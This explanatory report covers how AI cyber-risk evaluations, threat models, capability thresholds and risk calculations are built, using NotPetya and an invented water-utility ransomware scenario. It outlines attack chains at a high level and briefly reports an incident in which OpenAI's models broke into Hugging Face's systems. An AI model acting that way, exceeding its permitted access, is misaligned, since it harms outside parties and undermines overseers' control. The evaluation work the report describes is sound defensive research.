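# Shared threat models and testbeds for evaluating AI-enabled cyber risk

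## Threat models, testbeds and what a cyber evaluation is meant to show

An AI cyber evaluation is a structured test of how well an AI model can attack computer systems, or help a person attack them. The skills tested include finding flaws in software, writing code that exploits those flaws and moving through a company's network. AI developers run such tests before they release a model, and government institutes and outside firms run their own. Many early tests were puzzles from human hacking competitions, while newer ones simulate whole company networks or industrial plants. Defenders need the same skills to find and fix flaws, so a high score is not necessarily a bad result.

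A company executive or minister who has to act on the results usually wants to know whether releasing the model makes a catastrophic cyberattack more likely. Strictly, the answer is the difference between the expected harm from cyberattacks if the developer releases the model and the expected harm if it does not. No test measures either quantity. In 2026, after a round of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, a level above the one it had assigned to its earlier models. This uncertainty reflects the limits of the tests as much as the strength of the model.

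### Why a score is not a risk

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) gives an example of how a model's test scores can differ from the risk it poses. The two Cisco researchers wrote 100 requests of the kind an attacker might put to a chatbot in the middle of a job, such as how to search a Linux machine's system files for access keys. Three leading models of 2024 complied with at least 90% of the requests and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still rated the risk as moderate, because the chatbots speeded up people who already knew the techniques but did not let a novice run an attack from start to finish, or let one attacker reach many more victims. The models are long out of date, but scores and risk can differ whichever model is tested. The risk rating rests on the researchers' judgement, not on any count of attackers,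 and they expected a more accurate model to change it.

A model with a low score can also be dangerous. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model that fails a task may only have lacked the right tools. Its example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the memory flaws of one type in a benchmark. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

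Some researchers know these limits and use scores anyway. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders better access to AI than attackers get, concedes that a proper assessment has to cover the cost of adopting the technology, the resources of both sides and the size of the harm. Because that is so hard to do, it recommends using a model's capability level as a stand-in for risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge a related argument, that tracking a broad range of abilities works as an early warning because nobody can reliably predict which ones attackers will take up. That seems right, but an early warning is a reason to investigate, not an estimate of risk.

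### What counts as catastrophic

The usual precedent is NotPetya, destructive software that Russian military intelligence released against Ukraine on 27 June 2017. The White House called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history" (Axios, *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation*, 2018). *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) traces the standard damage figure of $10 billion to a White House assessment.

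The NotPetya attackers began with a small Ukrainian company that made tax software used by about 80% of the country's businesses. They got in with an employee's stolen password and through a server that nobody had updated for four years, then hid a back door in the software's updates. The Danish shipping company Maersk installed one of these updates on a server in its Ukrainian office. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), NotPetya then crossed Maersk's global network in seven minutes and encrypted the infected machines in about an hour. Cranes and gates malfunctioned at 17 port terminals, and Maersk had to replace 49,000 computers.

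*Pirates without Borders*, by the Federal Reserve economists Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), also estimates the losses of the victims' customers. The eight listed companies in the sample reported costs totaling about $1.8 billion, and their customers lost another $7.3 billion by a conservative estimate. This total of about $9 billion excludes hospitals, public agencies and all victims inside Ukraine, where three quarters of the reported infections occurred, so the $10 billion figure may well be too low.

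Official definitions of catastrophe differ on whether NotPetya would qualify. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. NotPetya's damage was about ten times the Californian sum if lost business counts as lost property, but it is unclear whether it does. The distinction matters because Maersk's former technology chief put the company's cost at $350 million, of which only $30 million went on recovery. Even with lost business included, NotPetya falls short of OpenAI's sum by a factor of twenty or more. Two teams that both say they test for catastrophic risk may therefore mean events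 that differ in size a hundredfold.

### The basic terms

NotPetya also supplies examples for much of the field's vocabulary.

- A *threat model* is a written account of who might attack what, by which steps, with what help from AI and with what harm. Example: a military hacking unit uses an AI model to break into a tax-software company, sends out destructive code with the next update and stops ports from working for a week.
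- An *attack chain* is the ordered stages of an attack, from gathering information to causing the harm. Example: NotPetya's authors entered the software company, planted a back door, waited for customers to install it and then set off the encryption.
- *Operational technology* (OT) means the computers that control physical processes. Example: the systems that run a port's cranes.
- A *zero-day* is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know of and so has not fixed. Example: the US National Security Agency kept a Windows flaw secret for five years, along with EternalBlue, its tool for exploiting it.
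- A *hardened target* is a system with current good practice in place, such as prompt patching (installing the maker's fixes) and multi-factor login. Counter-example: Maersk in 2017, where some servers still ran Windows 2000.
- A *testbed* is any controlled environment in which researchers can try out and measure an attack without harming real systems. Example: a copy of a shipping company's network in which an AI agent tries to get from an office computer to the crane controls.
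- *Uplift* is how much better an attacker does with AI than with the tools otherwise available. Example: novices with a search engine break into two test machines out of ten, and novices with an AI model break into five.
- *Elicitation* means the prompts, tools and computing budget with which evaluators bring out a model's full ability. Example: the better tools that took GPT-4 Turbo from 5% to 71%.

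Nearly every large AI developer treats the discovery of zero-days as a marker of serious danger, and several add attacks on well-protected systems, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body. NotPetya required neither capability. It used EternalBlue, an exploit leaked two months earlier for a flaw Microsoft had already patched. It also spread to patched machines by collecting passwords from unpatched ones and using them to log in. A model that cannot find new flaws could still help with an attack like this.

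### Kill chains and ATT&CK

Security professionals had ways of describing attacks long before anyone tested AI models for them, and most threat models for AI borrow from two of these. The Cyber Kill Chain comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin, where Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted a military idea to the intrusions that their employer had seen between 2004 and 2010. They divide an intrusion into seven stages:

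1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets.
2. Weaponization: the attacker packs an exploit and a remote-control program into a file.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the victim, by email for instance.
4. Exploitation: the hidden code runs.
5. Installation: the code sets up a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: the foothold connects back to the attacker.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker steals, alters or destroys data.

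The attacker has to pass every stage, so a defender who blocks one stops the attack. If an attacker has a 90% chance of passing each of the seven stages, and the stages are independent, the chance of passing all seven is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. An evaluator who tests only exploitation measures only one of these seven probabilities. Hutchins and colleagues make the same point about zero-days: a new exploit doesn't help an intruder if defenders recognise the rest of the operation from an earlier attack. The calculation leaves out retries, which real attackers make after a failure. The model also fits hands-on espionage better than NotPetya, which needed no operator once released.

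ATT&CK, maintained by the US non-profit organisation MITRE, is a much more detailed catalogue of attacker behaviour. MITRE's *Get Started* guide defines a *tactic* as the reason for an action and a *technique* as the way of carrying it out. For example, stealing credentials is a tactic, and reading passwords out of a computer's memory is a technique. The tactics have no fixed order, unlike the stages of the Kill Chain. The October 2026 version has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks, and 12 tactics and 78 techniques for industrial systems (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). MITRE compiles the catalogue from observed attacks, so it omits methods that nobody has yet used or detected.

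Analysts can use the same vocabulary and still describe an attack differently. MITRE's *NotPetya* (2019) entry lists three techniques from the industrial catalogue. Idaho National Laboratory used the same catalogue to describe the attack on Maersk alone and identified 19 techniques in a sequence of 31 steps. MITRE summarised the malware across all victims, while the laboratory reconstructed one victim's experience in detail, including steps that it judged likely. Both descriptions are reasonable, but tests built from them would be quite different.

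### From a test to a forecast of harm

A test score implies an increase in catastrophic attacks only if the model can do the task, the ability helps an attacker, attackers use it, and harm follows. Different people know the most about each of these steps.

AI evaluators know what a model can do because they control the elicitation, can repeat a task many times and can often test a version of the model without its safeguards.

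Offensive-security practitioners, whom organisations pay to break into their own systems, should judge whether an ability would help an attacker. They know how long each stage of a real job takes and what free software already does. Lukošiūtė and Swanda want evaluators to routinely measure how well attackers do without AI, using the tools they already have, as a baseline for comparison.

Threat-intelligence analysts follow criminal and state hacking groups, so they are best placed to see what attackers adopt. Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, shows why their knowledge matters. Language models write fluent scam emails at almost no cost, and several research teams have measured how well they do it. Yet in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, the FBI's complaints centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing. An industry group's count dropped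 suddenly that spring, when a provider of free web domains shut down its service. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably not the *bottleneck*, meaning the stage whose cost or difficulty limits the attacker, though they allow that slow adoption could be the explanation instead. Their figures end in 2024, and attackers' use of AI has advanced since then. MITRE's October 2026 release includes an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

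Infrastructure operators understand better than anyone else what happens after a successful break-in. Maersk kept about 80% of its shipping volume moving during the outage by working manually. It rebuilt its network from one intact copy of the servers that control access, which survived because a power cut had disconnected the office in Ghana that held it. Testing an attacker's skill, whether the attacker is human or AI, would not have revealed either fact.

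The main argument for joint work is that errors arise when one group has to guess about another's subject, as researchers did when they assumed that fluent emails were what scammers lacked. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. They call for frameworks that connect AI capabilities to real outcomes, and for governments to share classified threat intelligence with AI companies. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells AI security testing, and they disclose that it could profit from the recommendations. Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who have no stake in Irregular's business, had already called for AI researchers and security teams to work more closely together.

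### Four questions for any piece of evidence

1. Does the test match a step in an agreed threat model? Lukošiūtė and Swanda's 100 requests include none about getting into a network and none about moving from one machine to the next. NotPetya did its damage by exactly those steps.

2. Would another team get the same result? Developers have no common standard for elicitation, which the Frontier Model Forum gives as a reason why their results are hard to compare. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends opening the design, scoring and difficulty of tests to outside inspection. The price is that published solutions can end up in the training data of later models, whose scores then rise for the wrong reason.

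3. Has anyone checked the measure against real events? Researchers have published thousands of papers on adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that an AI system misreads them. As of early 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda knew of no documented case in which an attacker had caused harm with the mathematically optimised kind. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of cyber benchmarks, carries an explicit warning that such measures do not estimate the probability of real incidents.

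4. What decision does it inform? A success in a test can justify adding safeguards, while a failure is much weaker grounds for leaving them off. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, rates the cyber risk as "moderate" because the model did no better than other open models. That is a fair argument for releasing it alongside them, since attackers would gain little that they lack. It is no argument that open models as a group are safe. Meta also gave the model only a command line and Python to work with, so nobody can infer from the result what an attacker with a full set of tools could get out of it.

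## Threat models built from past attacks and expert judgement

A test can match a step in a threat model only if someone has written the threat model down. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published advice on how to write one, drawing on discussions among its six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Threat models are based mostly on records of past attacks and the judgement of people who know how attackers work.

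### How to write one

1. *State the assumptions.* The people writing the threat model set down what tools, skills and money the attack needs, how skilled the attacker is, and which kinds of software flaw they will consider.
2. *Choose scenarios.* They start from the worst outcomes, such as destructive attacks on infrastructure, and look for precedents such as NotPetya. They can also survey experts or hold workshops. A finished scenario names the attacker, the flaws and techniques, the stages of the attack chain and the likely damage.
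3. *Find the bottlenecks.* They go through the attack chain and mark the stages that hold attackers back and at which AI could help. One method is a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an imaginary attack stage by stage.
4. *Map the bottlenecks to tests.* For each marked stage they pick a test of whether a model can do it.
5. *Update.* They revise the threat model as incident reports, threat intelligence and test results come in.

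The Forum's advice is weakest on the mapping to tests, which connects a threat model to evidence. It only asks companies to "consider" this step, and its example of a suitable test, SWE-bench Verified, measures general software engineering. A model that repairs software well is probably also good at attacking it, but the score doesn't show which stage of an attack has become easier.

The Forum is more specific about *bottleneck assessments*, which test whether a model has an ability that experts believe would remove a bottleneck. It lists five tasks: planning an attack, discovering a zero-day exploit, writing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a network, and attacking a hardened target without human help. The Forum says evaluators should check whether a model does these tasks significantly better than an attacker could with other resources. It concedes that it is still unclear which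 combination of results would be conclusive.

### Google DeepMind's study of attack costs

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) carried out most of these steps and published the details in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argue that AI's main danger is that it could make the expensive stages of an attack cheap. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take an expert months, so few attackers can afford it. They propose tracking the cost of attacks much as statisticians track inflation, by choosing a basket of typical attacks and reassessing their cost as models improve.

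To fill the basket they analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, by attackers from over 20 countries, alongside Google's records of other intrusions. Attackers had asked for help with researching published flaws, adding encryption to malicious code and writing more persuasive scam emails, among other things. The researchers settled on seven typical attack chains:

- phishing
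- malware, including ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays
- denial of service, which floods a website with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept messages between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a web form
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page that other people visit

These categories overlap. The study files the ransomware attack on the lender loanDepot under phishing, but files WannaCry, which was also ransomware, under malware. The list therefore works better as a checklist than as a count of distinct threats. The records of AI use are also incomplete, because they cover only what known hacking groups did with Gemini, Google's model. An attacker who ran an open model on a private machine would not appear in them.

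For the bottleneck analysis, the researchers chose 13 high-impact attacks since 2010, including NotPetya, the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. Ten offensive-security experts at Google each took two attacks and estimated how many days a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. The researchers priced this work at $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any stage that took at least 10% of the total.

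| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

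The average for weaponization, the stage at which attackers prepare their exploits and malware, equals about five months of one expert's time. The $525,000 average for actions on objectives comes almost entirely from SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign that spread through a software supplier's updates. Without that case, the average drops to $16,500.

Each stage's share of the total cost limits how much AI can save at that stage. A model that did all the weaponization at no cost would cut the cost of these attacks by about 36% on average, compared with about 10% for exploitation. AI would have to help at several stages to reduce the cost of attacks drastically.

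The 10% threshold for a bottleneck is low. If all seven stages cost the same, each would make up 14% of the total and count as a bottleneck. A more serious problem is that a stage looks unimportant on this measure if a Google expert can complete it in two days, even if a novice could never do it. The study shows where AI could save skilled attackers money, but not where it would enable people who lack the skills to carry out attacks.

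### Fifty challenges, and what later models did to the result

The researchers then took 50 capture-the-flag tasks from the private library of Pattern Labs, a testing company. In these hacking puzzles, the attacker has to retrieve a hidden string. Some involved a single flaw, some required the attacker to avoid detection, and some simulated a small network. Because the tasks were not public, their solutions were unlikely to be in the training data of the model being tested, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model could issue up to 30 commands per task.

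The model solved 11 of the 50 tasks: both of the trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. It did best at staying hidden (40%) and writing malware (30%), and worst at gathering information (11%) and exploiting flaws (6%). It typically failed by using the wrong command options or by repeatedly trying small variations of an idea that did not work. In their public summary, *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) concluded that "present-day AI models" were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. This was a broad conclusion to draw from tests of one model limited to 30 commands.

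A current leading model is very unlikely to score anywhere near 11 on the same 50 tasks, given recent results on other tests. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models went from 27% on a different set of capture-the-flag tasks in August 2025 to 76% that November. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a committee of the US Congress that Anthropic's Mythos had completed every task in Cybench, a widely used hacking benchmark, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved a simulated network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). By September 2026 OpenAI had rated a model, Astra, as "critical" for cyber (*Path to Astra*). None of these results comes from the same 50 tasks, so they do not give a rate of improvement.

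Meserole argues that the progress should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year, and the leading models of early 2026 scored around 80%. If general software skill is this predictable, people writing threat models can plan for next year's models as well as the one they have just tested.

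The experts' cost estimates should remain valid longer than the test scores, because they are for attacks without AI. The study's criticism of other tests may also remain valid. Rodriguez and colleagues found that evaluators concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected evasion and persistence (keeping access to a system for a long time), although their own model did comparatively well at staying hidden.

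### A worked example: ransomware at a water utility

The example below and all its figures are invented. Its target is the kind that worries Meserole, who names water among the sectors with small, thinly defended operators. He says that such operators may not have been worth a skilled attacker's effort in the past, but that this will probably change as more of the work becomes automated.

| Field | Entry |
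|---|---|
| Actor | Three criminals who rent their ransomware from a supplier. One has some experience of breaking into company networks. None understands water treatment. |
| Target | A regional utility with two treatment plants, 200,000 customers and four IT staff. |
| Entry route | A remote-access gateway with a known flaw. The maker released a patch six weeks ago, and the utility has not installed it. |
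| Step 1 | Scan the internet for unpatched gateways and choose a victim that can pay. |
| Step 2 | Run a publicly available exploit against the gateway. |
| Step 3 | Move from the gateway to the server that controls logins, and obtain an administrator's password. |
| Step 4 | Copy customer records and delete the backups. |
| Step 5 | Encrypt the office computers and the workstations from which staff control the plants, then demand payment. |
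| Where AI helps most | Step 3. |
| Harm | Billing stops for three weeks. Staff run the plants by hand for five days, and the water stays safe. The cost is $6 million. |
| Disputable assumptions | An attacker can reach the plants' control systems from the office network. Staff can run the plants by hand for five days. Nobody patches the gateway for six weeks. The backups are within the attacker's reach. |

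AI helps most at step 3 because the criminals can get the tools for the other difficult steps elsewhere. The exploit is public, and they can rent the ransomware. But every network has a different layout, and finding a way through an unfamiliar one takes experience that two of the three criminals lack. An analyst using the averages in the DeepMind study would have concluded that AI helps most with weaponization. Those averages come from famous attacks, several of which needed custom-made malware, so they are a poor guide to a crime committed with rented software.

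The choice of step 3 also determines the test. Evaluators would place an AI agent on the gateway of a simulated office network and count how often it obtains the administrator's password. They would then give the same task to people with the criminals' level of skill, some with the model and some with only the usual free tools. A high score for the agent in a network full of puzzles would be much weaker evidence.

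An operator who knows nothing about AI could show that the threat model is wrong by supplying facts that further testing of the AI model would not reveal. For example, if the office has no connection to the plants, the attack would disrupt only billing. The harm would be far worse than five days of inconvenience if the only people who could run the pumps by hand retired last year.

The harm is also far from catastrophic, since it would take about 167 such attacks to reach the $1 billion threshold in California's law. It is unclear whether a campaign against 167 utilities would count as one incident. The Forum lists a version of this question as open, asking whether to worry about help that lets a single attacker do enormous damage or help that lets many novices do moderate damage at once. A risk model would put a probability on each row of the table, but we could not use those probabilities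 to decide which kind of harm to count.

### What the companies say they will act on

AI developers turn threat models into *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they promise to add safeguards or stop. The Forum collected its members' cyber thresholds as they stood in January 2026. The table paraphrases them and leaves out Microsoft's two lowest levels.

| Company | Whom the model helps | What the model can do | Defences of the target | Date of wording |
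|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A moderately skilled person, for instance with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking | Give "material uplift" in finding new, high-value flaws and automating their exploitation | Not stated | January 2026 |
| Anthropic | Not stated | "Significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks | Not stated | January 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Not stated | Give enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Not stated | January 2026; new version of the framework in April |
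| Meta | Nobody in particular: the first two levels concern automated attacks | (1) Compromise a company-sized network from start to finish; (2) find and exploit critical zero-days before defenders can patch; (3) cause widespread economic damage through fraud and scams | (1) Best practice, such as full patching and multi-factor login; (2) popular software that follows best practice | January 2026 |
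| Microsoft | High: low to medium skill. Critical: low skill, or well-resourced experts | High: "meaningful uplift" with highly disruptive attacks, including on critical infrastructure. Critical: help a low-skilled person exploit major flaws, or help experts carry out novel strategies | Critical, for experts: hardened | January 2026 |
| OpenAI | Not stated | High: remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating them from start to finish. Critical: find and exploit zero-days in many critical systems, or devise and run novel attacks, without human help | High: "reasonably hardened". Critical: hardened | January 2026; revision announced in August |

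Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) introduces lower "tracked" levels for some risks but none for cyber. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists other changes, including stricter security for models that reach a misuse threshold, but no new definition of the cyber level. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach beyond its current framework. Two weeks later, it still classified Astra using the existing definition of "critical".

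The Forum sees a consensus on two dangers: a model that lets non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that carries out an entire attack by itself. The wording it quotes from the companies supports this only loosely. Only Microsoft mentions low-skilled attackers, and Amazon's example of a moderately skilled attacker is someone who has studied the subject at university. Only Meta and OpenAI mention automating an attack from end to end, although Anthropic and Amazon mention automation. The companies probably share these concerns, but they have not agreed on a test for them.

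The six definitions describe too much help as "material", "significant", "sufficient" or "meaningful", and the Forum admits that the choice depends on each developer's judgement. Suppose the three criminals would get the administrator's password in two networks out of ten without AI, and in four out of ten with it. None of the definitions can be used to decide whether that increase is significant.

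The water utility example shows the other differences. If a model made step 3 easy, it would probably reach Microsoft's "high" level. It would not reach Meta's first level, because the gateway lacked a patch, or Amazon's, because the criminals used a known flaw. The answer would depend for Anthropic on whether the attack was sophisticated, for Google DeepMind on whether the harm was severe, and for OpenAI partly on whether a utility six weeks behind on its patches was "reasonably hardened". So even if all the companies accepted this threat model in full, some might add safeguards because of it while others did nothing.

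Experts and states get less attention than novices. The Forum notes that most frameworks do not discuss well-resourced hacking groups, and suggests that these groups may gain less from AI at first and may give more weight to international norms. NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released, is a strong counterexample to the point about norms. Microsoft's "critical" level explicitly covers expert attackers, and OpenAI's would too, since it depends on what the model can do rather than who uses it.

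The definitions also show that a threshold can be only loosely linked to a threat model. Google DeepMind says that it identifies the main paths to severe harm and then sets each level at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. The method is sound, but the resulting definition of the cyber level doesn't specify any path or ability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, sets the threshold for severe harm at about the level in California's law, roughly a hundredth of the threshold in OpenAI's older framework. Yet its top cyber tier matches the older "critical" level almost word for word, and its middle tier differs from "high" mainly in specifying help to "small organizations". If OpenAI had derived the tiers from the harm, a hundredfold change in the harm should have changed the abilities too.

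### Attacks without a precedent

All 13 attacks in the DeepMind study succeeded well enough to become famous. The study therefore leaves out attacks that nobody tried because they cost too much, which are the ones that cheaper methods would add. A catalogue of past attacks also cannot include new techniques. Meserole mentions malware, first seen in autumn 2025, that calls on a general-purpose AI model during the attack to write malicious functions on demand.

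Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, tried to allow for this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, of the kind that engineers write for nuclear plants and aircraft. The template, from researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI, is for an "inability" argument, which holds that a model is safe because it could not do serious damage even without safeguards. The argument runs as follows:

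1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, provided that it cannot enable any attack on a list of threat models. Each threat model combines an actor, a method and a target. In the main example, AI raises a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.
2. The model cannot enable that attack if it fails certain capture-the-flag tasks. Evaluators set the pass mark by finding out how non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks.
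3. The model does fail them, even with thorough elicitation.

Each level includes "defeaters", reasons why the claim might be false. One is that governments keep some attack methods secret, so a developer can't compile a complete list without working with national cybersecurity authorities.

To keep the list manageable, Goemans and colleagues propose testing at least the easiest threat models, reasoning that an AI model that cannot carry those out is unlikely to be dangerous in others. This inference is less reliable for AI than for people, whose skills tend to build on one another. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, failed half of the easy tasks in the DeepMind study but solved a hard one.

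The paper does not claim that any test will suffice for attacks that resemble nothing in the past. For those, it relies on monitoring after release, a plan for revising the safety case and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. It acknowledges that this could fail because the harm may arrive faster than the response, a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product, and nobody can recall an open model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the company's thresholds, is more optimistic about models that customers can reach only through the developer's servers, arguing that somebody will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse begins. That is plausible for ransomware and fraud, which criminals repeat many times, but it offers little reassurance about an attack like NotPetya, which crossed Maersk's global network in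 seven minutes.

OpenAI can no longer make the inability argument for Astra, because the company says the model has the abilities in question. A developer in this position has to argue that its safeguards will hold. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and offers early guidelines for training runs.

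### How experts anchor on what they know

People who estimate a quantity tend to stay close to the first figure or example they see, which psychologists call anchoring. The DeepMind survey could have anchored its experts in this way, because they read a detailed description of what the attackers had done at each stage and then estimated the cost of doing it again. This is a good way to estimate the cost of repeating a past attack, but it gives experts no reason to look for a different route that only makes sense with AI, such as trying a thousand clumsy break-ins at once instead of planning one carefully.

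The researchers asked the experts for ranges instead of single numbers. They also asked for the least that a sophisticated attacker might spend, so that the estimates would not include the original attackers' mistakes. For seven of the attacks, two experts made separate estimates before seeing each other's. For the other six, a second expert only commented on the first one's figures, which is a weaker check. All ten experts worked for Google, so they may share habits that a criminal or a water engineer would not have.

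Critics of the thresholds can also misjudge what is hard. The forum post called OpenAI's "critical" level "extremely high", but a model has since reached it. The post's other criticism has held up better. It objected that OpenAI ties its "high" level to automation, although AI might make human attackers much more effective well before it can replace them.

### Who chooses the test

A company that writes its own threat model also decides which tests count. Goemans and colleagues list this among their defeaters, since commercial pressure could lead evaluators to pick tasks the model does badly. Even without cheating, a developer in the water example could choose step 2 as the bottleneck, show that its model adds nothing to a public exploit, and report a low risk. The review of Google DeepMind's framework makes the related complaint that the company may involve outside experts "as needed" but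 does not specify when, in what role or with what information, or who inside the company can block a release.

Developers have several replies. In-house testers know how a model works and how the company trained it. The Forum counts this as an advantage, though it also warns of "blind spots due to organizational biases" when companies test their own safeguards. OpenAI consults outside specialists, and an internal Safety Advisory Group oversees its framework. The company also says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, even without direct evidence. Anthropic has promised outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions, according to the review of Google DeepMind's framework. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release.

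The best evidence for the companies' side is that OpenAI's own process led to an unwelcome result. In August 2026 it reported that Astra might be at the "critical" level, and in the same announcement disclosed a two-week pause in part of its training and an indefinite hold on its largest planned run. A company that chose its tests only to get reassuring results would not have reported this. But the announcement also followed an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, so OpenAI had a reason to slow down besides the threshold.

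Outside scrutiny has so far mostly covered subjects other than the choice of cyber threat models. For example, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes how Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Assessors can catch a scoring error by repeating a company's test, but someone who has worked in a treatment plant would have to help write the threat model to catch a wrong assumption about whether staff can run the plant by hand. Some governments have begun to arrange this kind of help through workshops.

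## Turning a threat model into numbers

The water-utility threat model lists the steps of an attack and the damage it would do, but not how often such attacks happen or how many succeed. A risk model adds those figures. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first systematic attempts to build such models for attacks that use AI. The research organisation SaferAI led the work, and Swanda of Cisco is a co-author.

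The researchers measure risk as expected harm, the average loss per year in dollars:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product, with one probability for each ATT&CK tactic that the attack cannot do without.

### A worked calculation

All the figures in this example are invented. An attack has five steps, and the attacker has a 0.55 chance of passing each. Criminals make a total of 200 attempts a year, and each success costs the victim $2 million. An AI model then raises the chance at one step to 0.9. The model also saves time, so the criminals make 300 attempts a year.

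- Without AI, the chance of success is 0.55⁵, or about 5%, and the expected harm is 200 × 5% × $2 million, or about $20 million a year.
- With AI, the chance of success is 0.55⁴ × 0.9, or about 8.2%, and the expected harm is 300 × 8.2% × $2 million, or about $49 million a year.

Harm more than doubles even though AI helps with only one step. Further progress at that step would add little, because even if the attacker never failed there, the other four steps would limit the overall chance of success to 9.2%.

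The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so that passing one does not change the odds at the next. That is unlikely, because a company that patches slowly probably also has weak passwords. Suppose the attacker has a 0.8 chance at each step against half of the victims, which are weakly defended, and a 0.3 chance against the other half, which are strongly defended. The average chance per step is still 0.55, but the overall chance of passing every step is much higher than the calculation gives. The last row of the table shows the extreme case, in which an attacker who passes the first step always passes the rest.

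| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Yearly harm without AI | Yearly harm with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 5.0% | 8.2% | $20 million | $49 million |
| Half weak victims, half strong | 16.5% | 18.8% | $66 million | $113 million |
| Steps succeed or fail together | 55% | 55% | $220 million | $330 million |

With a mix of weak and strong victims, harm before AI is three times as high as under independence, because the weak victims are compromised so often. AI then multiplies harm by only 1.7 instead of 2.5, since the weak victims were already easy to attack at the step where it helps. The increase in dollars is still larger. A modeller who wrongly assumes independence could therefore overstate AI's relative effect and understate the dollar harm it adds.

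Murray and colleagues deal with this by asking experts how often attackers pass each step once they have passed the one before. For the mixed victims, the correct answers would be 55%, 66%, 74%, 77% and 79%, because each success makes it more likely that the victim is a weak one. Multiplying these gives the correct overall chance of success, 16.5%. The method is sound, but it is hard for the experts to apply. An expert who forgot the condition and answered 55% for every step would understate the overall chance of success by more than two thirds.

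Conditioning on the previous step does not account for links between the chance of success and the other quantities. If an attack becomes more profitable, more criminals will probably try it, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defence. Murray and colleagues keep defences fixed because they think attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders.

### Nine scenarios

To choose what to model, the team listed combinations of attacker type, target and method, and refined the list over several rounds with four cybersecurity experts. They favoured attacks that already happen often and dropped combinations that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others or unlikely to benefit from AI. Their scale for attackers comes from the research organisation RAND and runs from OC1, a hobbyist, to OC5, a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

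| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
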